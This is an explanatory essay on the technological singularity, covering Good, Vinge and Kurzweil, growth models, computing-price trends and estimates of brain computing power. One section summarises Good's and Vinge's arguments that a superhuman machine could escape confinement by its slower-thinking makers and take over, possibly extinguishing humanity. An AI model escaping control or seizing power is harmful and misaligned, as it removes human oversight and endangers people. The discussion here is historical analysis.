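# The technological singularity and the objection that its proponents underestimate the brain

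## What the singularity hypothesis claims and where the brain enters it

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast for unaided humans to follow. The intelligence might belong to machines, to people with technologically enhanced brains, or to a mixture of the two. Its best-known proponents have placed it before the middle of the twenty-first century. The most prominent is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has published forecasts about machine intelligence since about 1990.

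Many neuroscientists and science writers object that the brain is far more intricate than Kurzweil and his allies suppose, and that people trained in computing are poorly qualified to judge it. This objection is stronger against some versions of the singularity than others, because some require a detailed understanding of the brain and others hardly depend on the brain.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

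The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates it with the function y = 1/x, where y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole. Its application to history goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a memorial article, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people had known them. The remark concerns technology in general and does not mention thinking machines.

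The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978.

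In the second sentence of the 1965 paper, Good wrote that to design an ultraintelligent machine, people need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He then offered a theory of how groups of neurons work together, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The "or" in his second sentence leaves open the possibility that somebody could understand thinking well enough to build it and still know little about the brain.

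Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word and the mechanism together. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) treated the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, accelerating progress would yield only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be sudden. Other animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would create a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

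In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) started from acceleration. He held that technology grows exponentially or faster because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and he defined the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it ruptures the fabric of human history. In his account, superhuman intelligence keeps the acceleration going once ordinary people can no longer think fast enough. He asked the reader to picture a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would spend part of it making themselves more intelligent. If they reached a million times the intelligence and speed of today's scientists, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

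None of this requires any quantity to become infinite, although the name suggests it. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) said his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. On that reading, "singularity" refers to a limit on what we can foresee.

### Three claims under one name

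People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. The term may mean that machines will exceed human intelligence, that technology will enhance or absorb human brains, or that progress will then keep accelerating as each improvement brings the next one sooner.

Von Neumann's remark describes only the runaway. Good's 1965 argument connects it to superhuman machines, and he uses the brain as a source of design ideas. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise describe a chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity, and their definition does not include enhanced brains. Kurzweil makes all three claims but emphasizes the enhancement of brains most, and he sees the singularity as a change in human intelligence.

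In practice, too, some of the claims could be true without the others. Machines might outdo people at every intellectual task while progress stayed fairly slow, because some problems are hard even for a very good mind. An editor of the book in which Good published his 1962 essay made this point in a note at the end of it. Good considered the opposite case, in which machine intelligence reaches a limit and the hope of an explosion in the sciences rests on specially bred men and women of genius. He rated it "odds on" that no such limit existed.

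The objection about the brain affects these two claims differently. Showing that no one will copy a human mind into a computer by 2045 would weaken the claim about enhancing and absorbing brains, but it would not affect Good's argument. The success of AI programs that owe little to neuroscience supports the claim about machines, but gives no reason to expect humans to merge with them.

### Neurons, synapses and glia

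A few terms recur throughout the dispute. A neuron is a brain cell that carries signals. It receives them mostly on its dendrites, branching fibres around the cell body, and sends its own down another fibre, the axon. The signal on the axon is a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where a spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a spike of its own. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists regard this as a large part of learning. Glia, the brain's other main class of cell, insulate axons, supply neurons with energy and clear away used chemicals, and some also influence the signals.

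By the usual current estimate, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells, mostly glia. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In 1962, Good assumed the cortex had 10 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses are much less precise. Kurzweil uses a hundred trillion connections, and other estimates are several times higher.

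### Vinge's four routes

Vinge saw four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up". Large computer networks, together with their users, might also wake up. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user could fairly be called superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The network route requires the least knowledge of neuroscience, because it uses the brains of the people in the network without anyone having to know how they work. Vinge's examples were software for group work, chess teams that pair a human with a program, and the Internet, whose influence he thought people vastly underestimated. He thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

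The first brain-computer interfaces would require almost as little knowledge of the brain. Vinge suggested that if the link is slow, engineers may not need to choose their target neurons carefully, because the person can learn to use whatever connection there is. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but its builders would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast connection to the brain's existing pathways would be harder still. Vinge's only suggestion was to have the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was still forming. He proposed trying this on animals and did not expect success in the first years.

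Improving the intellect biologically seems to require the most knowledge of the brain, at least if the method alters the brain directly. Good's selective breeding would not require that knowledge, but it would take generations.

The brain's role is less obvious in the case of computers, since a superhuman machine need not resemble a brain. But Vinge needed to estimate when computers would be powerful enough, and the human brain was the only available yardstick. He described a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. A minority of the participants thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years off. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, in which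 case the machines of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

Vinge took that last possibility seriously. If it was true, he wrote, there might never be a singularity. Computer hardware would stop improving early in the new century, because machines would not be clever enough to take over the design work needed to improve it further. Vinge's founding paper therefore already raised the suspicion that singularity forecasts underrate the neuron. Computers kept improving well beyond those years, so the levelling-off he feared in that case did not happen, but we can infer little about the neuron from this.

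Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building an artificial one. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in people, so building on them ought to be easier than finding out what humans are and then making machines that replicate all of it. This assumes that AI developers must first find out what humans are. If they can skip that step, building AI may be easier.

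Kurzweil relies on the brain more than Vinge does. He uses it to set a target for hardware, and he supports his software forecast with the prospect of reverse engineering it, which means working out how the brain operates well enough to build something that works by the same principles. In his reply to Kelly, he wrote that reverse engineering was not the only source of intelligent programs and had not been a major one until shortly before he wrote. He offered it as "an existence proof" that the necessary methods would be available within a couple of decades. He also places the merger of humans and machines in the brain. His 2005 book describes billions of nanobots, hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, working in the brain's capillaries and extending their owner's intelligence.

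### Why Good and Vinge saw danger

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. By 1965 he was more hopeful. He began his paper that year by writing that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In his most famous sentence, he called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

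Later writers often drop the condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat observes. Kurzweil's 2005 book, for example, quotes the sentence only up to the condition. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also reports finding an autobiographical note that Good wrote in 1998. In it, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

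Vinge reached a similar view by a longer argument. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that its makers could confine it, since a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly would find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time. Rules built into the machine, if strict enough to work, would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. Enhancing humans did not reassure him much either, because people have rivalrous instincts that evolved over millions of years, and a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder.

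Kurzweil is optimistic because he rejects the division between humans and machines on which these fears depend. He wrote in 2001 that the new intelligence will still represent human civilization, because people will merge with it and even its nonbiological forms will derive from biological designs. He expected those who choose to remain unenhanced to find the superhuman minds to be "their transcendent servants". The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, describes his career as an attempt to correct the picture of AI as an external threat.

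Kurzweil acknowledges the risks. His 2005 book says that the singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on destructive impulses, and according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, his 2024 book discusses perils for some twenty pages before dismissing them as unlikely. But much of his confidence depends on human brains merging with machines. If superhuman machines are built without drawing on the brain, and the merger comes late or never, he loses his main reason for expecting them to be on humanity's side, and the situation looks much like the one Vinge described.

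### The dates

Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results that were always about thirty years away, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

According to The New Republic, Kurzweil's 1999 book gave 2029 as the date for a machine to pass the Turing test, and in 2005 he gave 2045 as the year of the singularity. To pass the test, a machine must pass for a human in written conversation. Kurzweil's 2005 book also predicted that supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, that effective software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s, and that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how all the regions of the brain work.

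The last of these deadlines has passed, and nobody has such an understanding. Conversational machines, however, arrived earlier than forecast. Kurzweil remarks in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that an AI must now dumb itself down to seem convincingly human. The forecast about machines has therefore been more accurate than the forecast about the brain that was supposed to support it.

Kurzweil has kept both of his main dates. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, an American radio programme, he said that machines would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 and that he was "sticking with" 2045. On a podcast quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he again gave 2029, this time for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the usual range of human intellectual work. He added that 2026 would be too early to convince people. He presents this as the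 prediction he made in 1999, although passing a basic Turing test is a lower bar than artificial general intelligence.

Kurzweil has not moderated his prediction that people will merge with AI. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* describes an October 2025 lecture in which he said that molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. By 2045, he said, people would be "fully merged with AI" and their intelligence would be expanded a millionfold.

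### The objection in two forms

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity in 2008. Its introductory essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, makes both forms of the complaint, one about the brain and one about the singularity's proponents. It argues that the singularity timetable "underestimates the brain's awesome intricacy" and that researchers know almost nothing about how the brain creates consciousness. It also argues that singularity stories get respectful coverage because the people who tell them have impressive achievements, though usually outside neuroscience and biology. According to the essay, their arguments show a flawed grasp of neuroscience and a suspicious readiness to predict that death will be conquered just in time for them.

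The claim that Kurzweil underestimates the brain and the claim that he is unqualified to judge it call for different evidence. The first is about neurons, and his qualifications do not bear on it. His training matters when readers cannot check his claims and must decide how far to trust him. Even then it is only one consideration, because a forecast about neuroscience in 2045 is also a forecast about computers and scanners, which neuroscientists have no special training to predict. Kurzweil in turn accuses specialists of "scientist's pessimism", by which he means that they are so absorbed in the difficulties of their present work that they overlook the better tools to come. He gives the example of biochemists in 1990 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and could not see how anyone would finish it in fifteen years.

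The magazine's disagreement with Kurzweil is also narrower than its tone suggests. IEEE Spectrum calls the brain a very powerful and very odd computer and accepts that a machine could in time reproduce all its functions, including consciousness. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who wrote for the same issue, were confident that consciousness would arise in a machine but much less hopeful about uploading human minds, especially in time for anyone now living. The essay rejects the idea that all this could arrive within about twenty-five years, arguing that such a timetable grossly overestimates the speed of technical progress and underestimates the brain.

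## The mathematics of accelerating progress

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on his law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology grows at least exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Kurzweil thinks even experts project the present pace of change forward and ignore its acceleration, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He put the law into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

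### From feedback to a double exponential

The model starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which W changes, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to the knowledge already there, so its growth is exponential. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount and e is about 2.718.

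Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design each make a computer faster by some factor, and the factors multiply. He says much less to defend the second assumption. It implies that doubling the world's computing power always doubles the new knowledge gained each year, however much people already know, which is false if the easy discoveries come first.

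He then adds money. As computers improve, people spend more on them, so he lets the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially as N = c₃e^(c₄t) and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W now rises exponentially too. The solution has one exponential inside the exponent of another:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

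Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. The extra acceleration comes entirely from the growth in spending, which he assumes rather than derives. If spending levelled off, N would be constant and the model would give ordinary exponential growth.

### What the exponent does

A slightly more general equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dW/dt = kW^a

The constant k sets the speed at the start. The exponent a says how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. At a = 1, doubling knowledge doubles the rate of discovery, as in Kurzweil's simplest model. Below 1, doubling knowledge less than doubles the rate, and above 1 it more than doubles it. If W starts at 1 and a is anything other than 1, the solution is

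W = [1 − (a − 1)kt]^(−1/(a − 1))

When a is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and W rises like a power of time, which in the long run is slower than any exponential. When a is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((a − 1)k), where W becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The table uses k = 0.05 per year, so knowledge initially grows 5% a year in every row.

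| Exponent a | W after 10 years | W after 20 years | W after 39 years | W becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.9 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.0 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 1,600 | after 40 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | – | after 20 years |

After ten years the highest value is only 28% above the lowest, so with noisy data it would be hard to tell which law progress was following. After twenty years, one of the four values has reached infinity. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to the exponent. At a = 1.1, it would come after 200 years.

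Kurzweil's appendix includes these power laws and points out that even "the modest" dW/dt = W² leads to a singularity. He rejects them, writing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and that the trends so far fit a double exponential. He proposes dW/dt = W + W ln W as another way to derive that curve, where W ln W represents the benefits of a growing network such as the Internet. Because ln W grows so slowly, the right-hand side eventually falls below any power of W with an exponent above 1. Under this law, W outgrows an ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

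Kurzweil's equations therefore contain no special moment. To get dates from them, he has to compare the curve with an outside benchmark, and he uses the computing capacity of human brains. In the appendix, he projects that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

### A curve that did run to infinity

One well-known growth law has an exponent of about 2, and the date it gave for an infinite population has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might support faster growth per head. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, with a typical error of about 7%. The fitted curve reached infinity late in 2026. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic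 Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the exact day in the title, Friday 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the 1960 formula was more accurate than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but population began to fall behind it around 1993. Yakovenko finds that the same kind of law fits the figures from 1700 to 2000 if the date of infinite population is moved to 2030, but that the data diverge from it after 2000. For mid-2023, the 1960 formula gives about 54 billion people, while the actual population was about 8 billion.

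It would be unfair to call this a failed prophecy. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) describes the original paper as tongue-in-cheek, and the original also discusses how societies might keep their populations steady. But the case is a problem for anyone who extrapolates a feedback law. The equation had a plausible mechanism and three centuries of data behind it, yet it stopped holding within a generation, long before the planet ran out of room, because people chose to have fewer children.

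### Twenty thousand years in one century

Kurzweil also applies the law to progress as a whole. In 2001 he estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

If the rate of progress starts at one year per calendar year and doubles smoothly every ten years, the total over a century is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil does not show his working, but his figure comes out if each decade counts at the rate it reaches only at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. The same approximation reproduces his statement that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years, whereas with smooth doubling it takes 30. The discrepancy matters little to his argument, because 15,000 years of progress in a century would be just as startling, and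 he also says that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would raise the total.

A bigger problem is that a "year of progress" has no natural measure, whereas computing can be measured in calculations per second per dollar. Kurzweil therefore measures the pace of progress by the intervals between major innovations, and somebody has to decide which innovations are major.

### S-curves and the next paradigm

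The standard objection to extrapolating an exponential is that real growth runs into limits. In the simplest model with a limit, the growth rate is proportional to both the current size and the room left to grow. The result is an S-curve, also called a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, is steepest at the halfway point and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Rabbit populations in a fenced field follow this curve, as does the adoption of many products.

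The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has made this objection to Kurzweil for two decades. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated when an S-curve visibly diverges from the exponential it resembles. The gap reaches 15% when the quantity is at about 13% of its ceiling, so it can then grow only about sevenfold. Modis also argued that a process has little effect on society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size. A technology that is already transforming the world should therefore have only about tenfold growth left, far too little for a singularity.

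Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that engineers replace each exhausted method with a new one, and that the series of methods sustains exponential growth. He calls each method a paradigm and counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, applies only to the last. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such forecasts, observes that this separation between single technologies and the overall pattern lets Kurzweil get around the sceptics' objections. It also makes his claim of continued exponential growth hard to refute, since he can treat any stalled technology as one not yet replaced by its successor.

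Modis (2011) replies in *There Will Be No Singularity* that growth is slow between one S-curve and the next. Kurzweil points out in his 2001 essay that his own charts of communications technology and the Internet show such pauses. Modis adds that a chain of small S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve, which has its own ceiling.

That may eventually be true of computing, but Modis has predicted the ceilings poorly. He expected at most an eightfold increase in transistors per processor after 2012, but the largest chips of the mid-2020s hold well over ten times as many as those of 2012. He also put a temporary ceiling of 33% on Internet use outside the United States and the European Union, where well over half the population is now online. The early part of an S-curve gives very little information about its final height. Modis's rule about the tenth of final size avoids this problem only by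 assuming that the process will stop soon after people notice it.

In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only on a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis. Even then, the forecaster must show that paradigms exist to carry the trend and that they will not saturate. The law of accelerating returns therefore does not guarantee its own continuation, and each extension needs an engineering argument.

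### The choice of data

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that there has been any general acceleration to extrapolate. In *Singular Simplicity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Nordmann (2008) compared his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the contraceptive pill. One family's experience cannot settle the matter, and a longer list of recent inventions would change the impression, but a count of milestones also depends on what is included.

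A central chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book uses data that Modis collected. Modis merged fifteen lists of turning points, from the Big Bang to the Internet, into 28 milestones that get closer together towards the present. He acknowledges that one of the lists consisted of his own guesses and that another was a biology professor's class assignment. He also concedes that people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that this alone could produce the whole pattern.

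An exponential fitted to Modis's milestones predicted new ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. An S-curve fitted the milestones slightly better and put the next one in 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the milestones predicted by the exponential had not appeared. He suggested that the S-curve's milestone, due around 2033, might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. The missing milestones count against the exponential but only weakly support the S-curve, because a forecaster who considered the conversational AI of the early 2020s as important a milestone as the Internet would say the S-curve's prediction was a decade late.

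The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that innovation is in decline. He took about 7,200 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's count by world population. A curve fitted to the result peaks in 1873. Patents per head in the United States peaked in 1916. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004.

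Much of the decline Huebner found comes from dividing by population. He says the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster. In Kurzweil's equations total knowledge drives growth, and that total can accelerate while the average person contributes less. The patent series is also weak evidence, because the American rate had climbed back to 75% of its peak by 1999, according to *Accounting taking stock of big ideas*. Huebner's data do suggest that each innovation now takes more people, as we would expect if discoveries get harder. He also proposed that the limit may lie in the human brain, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might lift it. If the limit is in the brain, the decline is not an argument against the singularity, because Good and Kurzweil expect machines to remove that limit.

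*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* finds Kurzweil's general picture of the future more accurate than most people's but accuses him of cherry-picking examples. Commenters on the review list technologies that stalled, including processor clock speeds, drug discovery and crewed aircraft, whose speed record dated from 1976. Slow progress can still be exponential, however. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats exponential improvement as the long-run norm in every field, but at rates that differ between fields. This supports the shape of Kurzweil's curves but leaves no reason to expect one field to improve as fast as another.

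Nordmann's best argument concerns this step. Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to meet it. Nordmann wrote that assuming a similar law for medicine or brain science means extrapolating "an extrapolation". His example was a brain-computer interface, a device that exchanges signals between the nervous system and a computer. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts projected that the link would match speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that the trend ignored the intense concentration each bit demanded. Engineers have since got around this limit and made implants far faster by decoding the brain signals of attempted speech, a new method that nobody could have predicted from the trend.

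### Computing prices to 2026

Computing is the field where Kurzweil's law is most exact and therefore easiest to test. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a formula for S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^[6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

The projection is 10¹⁶ for 2023, the appendix's figure for one human brain, and about 10¹⁷ for 2026, with a doubling time of just under eleven months.

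The acceleration was real up to 2000, and others found it independently. Nordhaus, in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimated that computers improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War and then by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), found that performance for a given price doubled every seven years at first, then every 2.3 years, and every year since 1985.

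After that the doubling time stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that graphics processors, the chips that came to run most AI, doubled their performance per dollar only about every 2.5 years, and those used for machine learning about every two years. Epoch AI's more recent *Chip performance per dollar* estimates faster growth, 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, which is a doubling in about 21 months. By the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit that counts one calculation on 16-bit numbers as sixteen.

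AI chips are the right comparison, because Kurzweil's curve assumes cheap neural-network calculations from 2000 onwards. Epoch AI's figure works out to about 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers for $1,000. Counting every bit-operation as a calculation, the most generous measure the data allow, raises it to 1.4 × 10¹⁵. The formula's prediction is therefore between 80 and 1,300 times too high, and real hardware is roughly six to ten years behind it. Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise finds that the forecast for 2023 was off by two orders of magnitude on Kurzweil's own data.

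His defenders think the same history supports him. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends his chart to 2023 and describes the trend as having hardly slowed. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), by a technology investor, shows graphics chips taking the lead from ordinary processors and then losing it to chips designed for neural networks, much as the argument about paradigms predicts. They are right that the growth continued after Moore's law faltered. But the chart covers so many powers of ten that a hundredfold shortfall is hardly visible, and its points mark only the best machines of their day, as STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) explains.

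So growth has remained exponential but not double exponential. This makes a modest difference in the near future, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out that better software often brings large gains beyond those from hardware. Over decades the difference is large. At a steady 49% a year, $1,000 would buy the capacity that Kurzweil assigns to the whole human race around 2090, about forty years later than he forecast. He wrote in 2001 that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years, but this is true only if the growth rate itself keeps rising.

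### From computers to knowledge of the brain

Kurzweil writes in the appendix that formulas similar to those for computing hold for other technologies based on information, "including our knowledge of human intelligence", which he calls a primary source of the software that intelligent machines will need. He supports the computing formulas with a derivation and a century of price data, but in the appendix he only asserts that similar ones hold for knowledge of intelligence.

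The feedback that accelerates computing may not accelerate neuroscience. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and the improvement can be measured in the falling price of computation. Neuroscientists also benefit from faster computers and better scanners, but they have no agreed unit for measuring understanding of the brain, so they cannot plot its growth. It is also not obvious that each discovery about the brain makes the next one easier. If every tenfold increase in computing power and data added the same amount of insight, exponential progress in the tools would produce only linear progress in understanding. The neuroscientist David Linden denies that insight into the brain grows exponentially. Kurzweil assumes that it does, or at least that it grows fast enough for engineers to reverse engineer the brain on his schedule, and most of his dispute with neuroscientists is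 about that assumption.

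## Estimating the brain's computing power

In 2001, Kurzweil worked out his benchmark, the computing capacity of one human brain, by multiplying three numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps)

He assumes that the connections do nearly all the calculating, each about ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001. He largely discounts the rest of the neuron because he thinks most of its complexity serves to keep the cell alive. He calls the total "conservatively high".

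In the 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he estimated that a functional simulation, which does what each brain region does without copying its cells, would take 10¹⁶ cps. Simulating the important nonlinearities (responses not proportional to their input, such as thresholds) in every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps, because he allowed 1,000 calculations in that case for each signal that crosses a connection. He used the lower figure for his dates.

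Kurzweil's total is more defensible than the numbers he used to reach it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence and found that most estimates of the number of synapses lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, so Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ is at the low end. But Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second is close to a connection's top speed, and real neurons are inactive most of the time. Lennie (2003), whose work Carlsmith cites, calculated from the brain's energy supply that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

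Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per neuron per second, which means that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. If those are the events to count, Kurzweil overstated their number by a factor of 20 to 2,000. But he allowed only one calculation for each event, which may be far too few.

### Retinas, molecules and energy

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecast Vinge cited, based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of neurons. He chose the retina because scientists understand its function fairly well and robot-vision programs do something similar (Moravec, 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). About a million fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching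 the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay that repeats this calculation, calls the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation". The result depends heavily on scaling by size. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹² operations per second. The starting figure may also be too low. According to Carlsmith, neural networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells can use ten million operations per second or more for each cell. If each of the million cells needed its own network, the retina would take 10¹³ operations per second, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina.

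Moravec checked his estimate against chess. By his measure, computers reached world-champion level with about one-thirtieth of human computing power, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov's brain could be only one-thirtieth efficient at chess. Nobody has measured that efficiency, so the check proves little. Moravec also acknowledged that his total allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of groups of a thousand neurons.

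The answer therefore depends on how much detail the program has to reproduce. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail in their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, whose figures Carlsmith reports. A model of populations of neurons would take about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a model of individual spiking neurons 10¹⁸. Adding the chemistry of each cell's metabolism raises the figure to 10²⁵, and tracking the random behaviour of single molecules raises it to 10⁴³. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants placed the necessary level between spiking neurons and metabolism. This range still spans a factor of ten million, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended.

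Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than thirty experts, asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform. He compares this to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. Studying the old bridge may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it won't show the smallest number that would do, and the bridge has no single "equivalent" in bricks.

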